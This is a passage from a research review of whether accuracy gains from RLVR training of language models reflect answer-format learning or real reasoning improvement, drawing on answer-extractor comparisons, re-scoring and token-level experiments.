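| One 7B pair on MMLU, pilot prompt | 31% |
| 32B pair | 2% |
| GSM8K and MATH-500, extractors that read only the box | 1% |

The 56% figure is for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which finds many answers that the base models state outside a box. If the extractor's main function doesn't return a letter, its evaluation script searches the text for one. Without this last step, the share rises to 84%, and the reported gain in the ARC-Challenge example rises from 1.0 to 12.8 points. Naming the repository is therefore not enough to identify the extractor.

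The 31% comes from a pilot with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version on MMLU. The pilot prompt replaced the template's default message with a different request for a boxed letter. The gain was 18.0 points with a box-only extractor and 12.4 points with the fixed extractor. With the study's two main prompts, the share for the same pair and test was 88% and 86%.

Most of those 12.4 points came from the trained model stating an answer more often, which the definition does not count as format. The fixed extractor extracted answers from 54.8% of the base model's responses and 75.8% of the trained model's. Accuracy among those answers was almost the same (55.8% and 56.7%). Raising the base model's extraction rate to 75.8%, with the same accuracy among extracted answers, would have added 11.7 points.

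For the 32B pair, Lyu compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Across the nine comparisons that met the criteria, the reported gains total 94 points, of which only 2 are format gain. The interval for format gain's share of the total runs from −19% to 20%. Before generating these responses, Lyu had said that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7B and smaller.

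This share is low under both prompts, but for different reasons. When prompted to box its answer, the 32B base model did so in 99% of its multiple-choice responses, so training had almost no room to improve the format. The reported gain was 6.4 points, compared with 5.8 when measured with the fixed extractor.

In the seven of nine comparisons that used the plain prompt, the agreement looks more like a coincidence. The MATH extractor found a box in at most 3% of the base model's responses and 12 to 19% of the trained model's, so its gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points came from a small number of boxed answers. The fixed extractor read most of both models' responses and gave gains of 10.4 to 12.8 points. The gains are similar but depend largely on different responses. A format share compares only the sizes of two gains, so a share near zero doesn't prove that the strict extractor measured the right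 thing. A single pair also isn't enough to tell whether model size, the DAPO method or the base model made the difference.

On GSM8K and MATH-500, 96 to 97% of readable responses contained a box both before and after training. Box-only extractors therefore missed few answers at either stage, and the gains measured with them almost equalled those measured with the fixed extractor. The large format gains that Chang and colleagues found on GSM8K are consistent with this, since their small Qwen model seldom used the requested `####` at first.

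On these tests, extractors that take the last number anywhere in the response gave measured gains about a quarter smaller than the fixed extractor did, so a lenient extractor can understate a real gain.

In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed extractor itself failed. On 100 questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU, it scored the trained model 19 points below the base model. But it extracted answers from only 53 of the trained model's responses, compared with 80 of the base model's, and accuracy on those responses was slightly higher after training (75.5% against 73.8%). The box-only MATH extractor showed no change because it could not extract answers from either model's responses.

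### No published gain was split

Lyu generated all the responses behind these gains, using Lyu's own prompts. The repositories that supplied the box-first extractors don't use them that way on most of these tests. The 82% therefore doesn't estimate how much of any published gain is due to format.

The *SimpleRL-Zoo* paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. With the prompt that asks for a box, the score for Lyu's responses rises from 24.0% to 55.8% under a box-only extractor and from 53.6% to 57.4% under the fixed extractor. The three scores after training are within 2 points of each other, while the starting scores are up to 30 points apart. A starting score that was measured too low could therefore explain much of the published gain. However, the two evaluations used different questions, prompts and sampling, so only the original responses could show whether it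 does.

The published gain for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro gives less reason for suspicion, because it is much closer to the results from Lyu's fixed extractor than to those from the box-only extractor. *General-Reasoner* (Ma et al., 2025) reports a gain of 3.8 points for the SimpleRL-Zoo version. Across Lyu's two prompts, the gain is 2.4 and −1.6 points with the fixed extractor, and 15.6 and 25.2 points with the box-only extractor.

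Lyu also surveyed 18 releases of reasoning models to see how their multiple-choice results outside the training domain were produced. Of the 17 results, 13 came from extracting an answer from generated text, one came from the probabilities the model gave to the options, and three had no stated method. Most of these results could therefore contain a format gain, but its size can't be determined from the survey.

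### Re-scoring a new training run

Lyu's data don't show whether the large format share comes from testing outside the training domain or from multiple-choice answers. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) provide a useful comparison because they trained and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same kind of multiple-choice question. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. Most of their runs added noise to each update to limit what the finished model could reveal about any one training problem.

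The strict extractor recognised an answer in 64% of the starting model's CommonsenseQA responses. One reason was that it treated some responses that discussed several options as giving conflicting answers. Re-scoring each response by its last explicit answer raised the starting score from 46.2% to 66.8%. The table shows the gains before and after re-scoring, in percentage points, and the format shares calculated from them.

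| Training | Strict gain | Gain after re-scoring | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with privacy noise | 24.7 | 4.7 | 81% |
| GRPO without privacy noise | 31.1 | 10.5 | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct letter, with noise | 25.5 | 5.0 | 81% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own accepted responses, with noise | 6.2 | 0.0 | 100% |

The 81% for GRPO is close to Lyu's result, even though this test was within the training domain. Multiple-choice answers may therefore matter more than the change of domain, at least for small models.

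The fine-tuning on accepted responses also comes close to isolating format learning, which earlier studies did not do. The model trained on its own responses that the verifier had marked correct. Its accuracy rose 6 points under the strict extractor but did not improve under the other extractor. The privacy noise may have prevented it from learning more.

Zhao and colleagues chose the re-scoring rule after seeing strict scores for four of their models, which gave them some room to pick a favourable rule, but they fixed it before re-scoring those models. The remaining gain for GRPO with privacy noise has a 95% interval of 2.9 to 6.6 points, so format doesn't explain all of the original gain.

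When the scorer also accepted completed answers without a box, the gain from private GRPO on MATH fell from 2.5 to 1.3 points. All of the remaining gain came from the 668 problems on which the starting model had given no boxed answer. A net loss on the other 3,831 problems lowered overall accuracy by 0.24 points. Some of the remaining gain may therefore come from responses that now reach an answer.

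### A corrected test with almost no gain

Correcting the evaluation sometimes leaves almost no gain. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a Qwen3 model trained by on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and learns from a stronger model's token probabilities. On 200 GSM8K problems, the trained model scored 90.5% under the corrected evaluation and the starting model scored 89.5%. The difference is two answers, well within what chance could produce.

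This is weaker evidence about format gains than it may seem, because the training was not RLVR and the faulty test made the trained model look broken, not improved. The model's reasoning filled the 512-token limit before it wrote a boxed answer, so a fallback rule took a number from the working. The corrected test accepted only boxed answers, but it also turned off the long reasoning mode and raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extractor. The starting model also had little room to improve on GSM8K.

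### Errors in extraction and comparison

Other studies have measured how often automatic scoring goes wrong, but most did not compare a model before and after training. According to Lyu's review of the field, Molfese and colleagues found in 2025 that rule-based extraction often underestimates models that answer multiple-choice questions in free text. They also found systematic errors in extractors built from language models, so replacing the rules with a model doesn't guarantee accurate scores.

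*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) found that answer extractors made errors in both directions when scoring models that answer questions about images. One rule assigned every response to an option, and another accepted only a letter. On 110 responses that had ignored the requested format, human readers found that the model had committed to an option only 23% of the time, but the rule that always picks an option marked 72% correct. The letter-only rule marked wrong the 17% of responses that stated the correct answer in words. On the full set of 1,670 questions, one model scored 44% under one rule and 66% under the other, and neither these scores nor their average is its true accuracy.

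An extractor may also find the right answer but fail to match it to the answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang et al., 2025) tested rule-based verifiers on responses from a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On WebInstruct-Verified, where answers take many forms, the verifiers accepted fewer than 60% of the correct responses.

*General-Reasoner* found a larger gap on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct. A rule-based verifier built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% of them, while a trained verifier model accepted 78.7%. The rule-based verifier did worst on lists and free text, but it also rejected multiple-choice answers that gave the text of an option instead of its letter. Because Gemini supplied the reference judgements, its mistakes affect both percentages.

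Some of the rejected answers differ from the key only in notation. In one example from *TinyV* (2025), the key ends an interval with +∞ and the model writes ∞. In another, the two answers differ only in the spacing in f(x) = 2x.

RLVR can change how often these errors occur when the same rules supply the training reward. Verma points out that if a parser rejects correct answers for cosmetic reasons, the model learns to write answers in the form the parser accepts. The model could then gain under that parser just by learning to write +∞. A fallback that finds unboxed answers would not reveal this format gain, because the error occurs in the comparison with the answer key.

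### Cheap checks on a reported gain

Lyu recommends naming the extractor, reporting its extraction rate on the starting model, and re-scoring the saved responses with a second extractor. None of this requires repeating the reinforcement learning. The name should identify the exact version and every fallback step, since omitting one step from the extractor changed the gain in the ARC-Challenge example by almost 12 points.

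Researchers can measure the extraction rate before reinforcement learning begins. For Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice tests, the simple-evals extractor found an answer in 6% of responses, the MATH extractor in 29% and the Qwen2.5-Math extractor in 88%. If the rate is low, training could produce a large gain in measured accuracy just by changing where the model puts its answers.

A high extraction rate can still mislead, as with the last-number rule. Verma recommends checking any extractor against a hand-labelled sample.

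Re-scoring saved responses estimates the format gain directly and needs no GPU. It also avoids the noise of running the model again. When Xu and colleagues tested an untrained Qwen3-8B twice with greedy decoding, 16 of 200 verdicts changed because the server processed many requests at once. When it processed one request at a time, 4 still changed.

The second extractor must work about equally well on both models' responses. On the Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair, one permissive extractor from Lyu's pilot found an answer in 80% of the base model's MMLU responses and almost 100% of the trained model's. It therefore produced a gain of 14.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the fixed extractor, and the format share fell from 88% to 55%. Reporting how often the second extractor finds an answer for each model would reveal this problem.

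*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a study of English and Korean benchmarks, follows much of this advice. It reports separately how often each model boxed its answer, how often a fallback rule found an answer, and how often neither happened. The researchers also improved their Korean extraction rules and re-scored every response.

They still count responses as wrong when extraction fails, because following the format partly reflects how well a model follows instructions in that language. This is fair if users need the format.

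*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) avoids extracting the answer from the original response by having the model generate its answer again in a simpler form. This method agreed with human judgement better than handwritten rules did. But if the original response had no answer, the extra step might supply one and so hide a difference that users would notice.

Evaluators can also score multiple-choice tests without generating text, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. This removes the extractor, but the result still depends on the prompt. In Verma's tests of Qwen3-14B on MMLU, the model scored 75.8% by this method with a plain prompt and five worked examples. With a chat template it scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the answer letter did not reliably appear at the position being scored.

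## What improves after format is accounted for

Re-scoring to count answers that the grader missed shows how much of a gain remains, but not what it consists of. To find out, researchers have classified the errors that disappear during training, trained models on their own correct solutions, and copied single words from a trained model into the starting model's responses. In several cases, the results rule out the answer marker as the main cause of the gain. They provide less evidence about other changes in form, such as finishing a response or opening it in a particular way.

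### Which errors disappear on MATH-500

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, and classified its errors on MATH-500 before and after training. Two runs used RLVR, one on competition mathematics and one on questions from many subjects. Two others used a reward model that had no access to an answer key, one on mathematics prompts and one on ordinary chat prompts. The table gives percentages of the 500 problems.

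| Version | Correct | Sound reasoning, misformatted answer | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.6 | 1.8 | 26.6 |
| RLVR, mathematics | 79.8 | 0.6 | 19.6 |
| RLVR, many subjects | 77.6 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Reward model, mathematics | 78.8 | 0.4 | 20.8 |
| Reward model, chat | 79.2 | 0.8 | 20.0 |

A perfect answer extractor would have raised the starting score by at most 1.8 points. Misformatted answers fell by 1.0 to 1.4 points, which accounts for 13 to 19% of the gains. The rest came from fewer reasoning errors.

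The reasoning errors include missing answers, though. Another language model first sorted the errors, and Yin and colleagues then applied two rules and read the remaining format errors themselves. They counted responses that looped, restated the problem or broke off unfinished as reasoning errors, but don't report how many such responses there were. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended conversation, 25.6% of the starting model's responses ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after RLVR on mathematics. Arena-Hard uses different prompts, so these figures can't be carried over to MATH-500, but the starting model clearly had trouble ending its responses. Some of the seven-point fall in reasoning errors may come from responses that now finish.

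The speed of the gain is another reason for caution. A separate one-epoch run, with only four batches of prompts, scored 75.6% on MATH-500, achieving about half of the eventual gain from RLVR on mathematics. On HumanEval, a programming test, the same short run scored 7.3%, compared with 58.5% for the starting model, but the longer run reached 81.1% by the fifth epoch. The model is very unlikely to have forgotten and relearned programming in that time, and Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly the model learned the response format in each run.

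The chat run is the best evidence against the view that the gains come from learning to mark the answer. Only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, and its reward did not depend on putting the answer in a box, yet the model gained 7.6 points on MATH-500. The result counts equally against the view that checking answers taught the model mathematics, because this run used a reward model instead. A reward model scores the whole response and probably gives higher scores to complete, orderly ones, which may be enough to bring out skills the base model already had.

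### A model's own correct solutions

If RLVR mainly taught a model to finish and mark its answer, fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses should work nearly as well, because the verifier could read the answer in each of them. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. They drew 256 responses to each of 7,500 training questions, kept up to eight correct ones per question and fine-tuned the model on those. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the starting model on correct responses from the RLVR-trained version. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

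| Model | Training questions | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct responses | 74.7 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the RLVR model's correct responses | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| Trained with RLVR | 80.9 | 74.8 |

Fine-tuning the model on its own solutions recovered 0.8 of the 12.2 points that RLVR added on MATH-500. Accuracy on the training questions rose by much more, so the model may have memorised those questions and lost some general skill, which would hide a format gain. But fine-tuning on the RLVR model's responses improved accuracy on new problems too, so those responses must have contained something useful besides a readable answer.

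It is unclear what that was. The RLVR model's responses were not noticeably longer, and they contained no more words such as "wait" that often signal rechecking. Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR produced good responses that were absent from the starting model's output distribution. The experiment doesn't establish this, because an approach that the starting model used only rarely could have the same effect.

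This result is more convincing than many because a badly matched prompt probably did not lower the starting score. That score, 62.6%, is close to the 61.8% that Liu and colleagues measured for the same model without a template.

### Do larger gains after more pretraining rule out format?

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions for everyday tasks. A model receives a goal, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker, and must write a set number of steps. An 8B judge model decides whether the steps contain a failure that would prevent the goal from being achieved. This is not strictly RLVR, because the judge is a language model rather than a deterministic checker. Additional rewards cover step numbering and length.

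*How2Everything* applied the same fine-tuning and then the same reinforcement learning to checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B from different points in pretraining. Fine-tuning added 3.4 to 5.4 points at every checkpoint, while the gain from reinforcement learning grew from 3.6 points at 10% of pretraining to 20.3 points at the end. The paper argues that a weak checkpoint could learn a format as easily as a strong one, so something other than format learning must explain the growth.

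Format learning alone can produce larger accuracy gains in stronger checkpoints, so larger gains don't by themselves show that anything else improved. If reinforcement learning raises the share of readable responses from 50% to 100% and changes nothing else, a checkpoint that gets 8% of its readable responses right gains 4 percentage points in accuracy, and one that gets 40% right gains 20.

The low rate of remaining format errors is better evidence. At the end of pretraining, only 3.4% of the model's responses had the wrong number of steps. If those had succeeded as often as the others, the score would have risen by less than one point. Fine-tuning had also trained every checkpoint on the required format before reinforcement learning began.

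A second test in *How2Everything* is more consistent with the format explanation, but it can't establish whether the gain comes mainly from format. The test assumes that such a gain should transfer to topics absent from the training data. Training Qwen3-8B on all 14 topics added 10.1 points, training on science alone added 9.4, and training on food alone added 5.6. The science result supports the format explanation by that criterion, but a habit of including every necessary step and quantity would also transfer, and that habit makes instructions better.

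The form of a response can sway the judge. Without the length reward, Qwen3-8B's score rose to 67.0% instead of 48.6%, and its responses grew to about one and a half times the length of the reference instructions. With length controlled, there were still gains of 8.8 points with GPT-5 as an outside judge and 8.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 is not fully independent, since its verdicts were used to train the 8B judge.

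### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a response the gain arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated new responses by running both models on the same text and comparing their most probable next tokens at each position. If the tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the starting model.

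The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77 to 109%), although the trained model supplied about 4% of its tokens. Every hybrid response began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. To separate the effect of this opening from that of later choices, Zhang and colleagues also forced the starting model to begin with "Alright" and then let it write the rest.

| How the response was written | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
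|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | 0% |
| Starting model after "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| The same, with its own top token where the models differ | 14.7 | 51% |
| The same, with the trained model's token where they differ | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100% |

After the same opening, the trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points (95% interval: 3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the gain. Less random sampling accounts for only 1.5 of those points, based on the control in the third row, and the rest depends on which token the trained model prefers.

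Learning an answer marker probably doesn't explain the gain here. The training prompts specified a line beginning "Answer:", but the tests required a box and graded only boxed answers. If the model had learned to strongly prefer the training marker, its test score would have been lower.

Missing answers explain little of the gain either. In a separate comparison on AIME, 12.2% of the starting model's responses had no final answer. If those had been correct as often as the rest, the model's accuracy would have been about 11.4%, leaving 7.9 points of the 9.3-point gain unexplained. This calculation probably overstates the effect of missing answers, since unfinished responses probably come from harder problems more often.

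The training record is also evidence of improvement beyond format. The share of responses without a valid answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%, while accuracy on the training problems rose from 7.1% to about 50%. At first, about 12% of the valid answers were correct. If that rate had not changed, the drop in invalid answers would have raised accuracy to just under 12%.

Zhang and colleagues examined the borrowed tokens in 38 successful hybrid responses to problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 75% were ordinary changes of wording, about 16% involved formula markup, headings or punctuation, and only 2% changed a number. These counts don't show which replacements mattered, because no experiment borrowed one kind at a time, and a small change of wording can change the rest of the response. The borrowed tokens also made the responses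 longer, with an average of 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the starting model's average.

Copying the trained model's visible habits did not reproduce its accuracy. The trained model writes "Wait" far more often than the starting model does, but a rule that forced "Wait" after certain headings cut accuracy to 4.5%. Anyone who attributes the gains to format would have to explain why the same word helps in some places and hurts in others.

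### When an opening changes the calculation

The opening word is harder to classify. "Alright" contains no mathematics and would usually be considered style, yet it produced a third of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect in Olmo-3-7B. Making the model begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

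The researchers chose this opening without an answer key, by looking for one after which repeated responses to the same problem tended to agree. In their own GRPO run, the opening's probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the starting and trained models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. A change in how responses begin could therefore account for most of that run's gain.

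Beginning a response with "Okay" appears to raise accuracy because the word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When responses began with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

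These results are evidence against a clean division between format and reasoning. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can build on what it has already written. Step breaks, written intermediate results and a habit of continuing to the end may therefore all help it compute the answer. An evaluator can't remove these features from a response and judge the remaining reasoning, because the later text depends on them.

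Length alone doesn't explain the effect of the opening. It raised Olmo's average response from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings led to roughly twice as many tokens and scored below the model with no fixed opening. The position of the word mattered more. Inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph gave scores of 69 to 71%, while inserting it at the third to sixth gave 23 to 30%, below the 38% without it. The word seems to change how the model approaches the problem, but only when it appears near the start.

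The objection is much weaker for the answer marker. Two scorers can be run on the same text, so when only one of them finds an answer, the difference cannot come from the reasoning. Chang, Zhang and Wu also taught a preference for one marker using solutions that were identical up to the final line. No comparable procedure exists for openings and step breaks, and Olmo's 36-point rise would remain under lenient scoring.

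It isn't clear why an opening recovered all of the gain in one study and 35% in the other. Harder problems can't fully explain the difference, since Qwen3-14B with a fixed opening also matched its trained version on AIME 2024. The models and training runs also differed. Wang, Dravid and colleagues trained their Qwen model on MATH problems, while Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller model on a different collection. If a training run changed more than the opening, later choices would account for a larger share of the gain.

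### A real gain without a new ability

Whether a gain comes from format and whether RLVR gives a model a new ability are separate questions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied the second by counting a problem as solved if any of k responses was correct. Trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but their starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32B starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The researchers conclude that RLVR raises the probability of solutions the starting model could already produce.

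When k is large, format has little effect on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is credited as correct. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and many responses were badly formatted, but with enough attempts the models also produced readable correct ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts but boxes only a tenth of its answers, independently of whether they are right. A strict scorer credits 5% of its attempts, yet the chance of at least one credited answer in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%. A model that always boxes its answer but solves the problem only 5% of the time has the same chance. So when a base model catches up with the trained model at large k, its deficit at small k could have come from format or from unreliable reasoning.

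In a larger run on the AIME problems with Zhang and colleagues' model pair, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.3% to 19.8%, and missing answers seem to explain little of this gain. With 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The trained model was therefore more accurate on a single attempt, but this test gives no sign that it could solve a wider range of problems.

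Kim and colleagues found that RLVR raised accuracy by 36.6 points on training questions that the starting model had solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, and by 0.5 points on questions it had never solved. Most of the improvement came from more reliable answers to problems the model could already solve some of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that a base model given many attempts often reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. They counted a response as correct only if its answer was right and a judge model accepted its reasoning. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and absent on Minerva Math. When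 they reproduced the training, correct reasoning on AIME 2024 increased within the first 20 steps, so early gains need not all come from learning the format.

Wen and colleagues' evidence depends on an 8B judge, although they ran it several times on each response and checked difficult cases by hand. The judge also requires complete reasoning, so a base model may lose credit for a sound solution if it skips steps in the write-up. When Yue and colleagues read solutions themselves, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. The dispute over new abilities remains open, but neither side's evidence implies that the single-attempt gains come mainly from learning the format.

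### When the remaining gain is large

Longer training probably leaves a larger gain after format is accounted for. Yin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both started from Qwen3-4B-Base and measured almost the same initial accuracy on MATH-500, 71.6% and 71.1%. Yin and colleagues' RLVR run on mathematics reached 79.8% after 60 steps and about 61,000 sampled responses, while Zhang and colleagues' run reached 84.4% after 460 steps and about 471,000 responses. Few answers were misformatted at the start, so the extra 4.6 points can't come mainly from answers the grader had been unable to read. The two groups also used different algorithms and training problems, so length may not be the only cause, but Du and colleagues also saw lenient accuracy rise when they extended a short run.

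The starting model matters at least as much. Using Yin and colleagues' recipe, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 3.2 points on MATH-500 from RLVR on mathematics but lost 1.0 from RLVR on many subjects. Its accuracy on GPQA rose from 10.1% to about 20%, which is still below the rate expected from guessing. Much of that rise may therefore have come from giving a valid option more often. In Chang, Zhang and Wu's GSM8K runs, OLMo-2 kept about 4 points of its gain under lenient scoring, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept none.

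Larger models can appear to gain more from RLVR because of factors other than reasoning. RLVR on mathematics added 14.0 points on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 8.2 for the 4B version, but the 8B model started 3.2 points lower on that benchmark and almost 26 points lower on HumanEval. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at programming, so the test conditions probably lowered its starting score.

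On MBPP, another programming test, the 8B model often wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made its code invalid. When Yin and colleagues fixed this, the model's score before RLVR rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Without the fix, RLVR would have appeared to add about 55 points instead of 23. Lyu found almost no format gain on multiple-choice tests for the larger Qwen2.5-32B pair, but no study has compared the format gain across model sizes using the same training recipe.

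Format tends to explain less of the gain on harder problems. By the calculation above, about 85% of the gain that Zhang and colleagues measured on AIME remains after fully accounting for missing answers. Format-only training also recovered a much smaller share of the gain on AIME than on MATH-500. A hard test can still show no improvement if it differs too much from the training problems. Wen and colleagues suggest this is why they saw no improvement on Minerva Math, which includes physics questions with free-form answers, whereas the DAPO training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.
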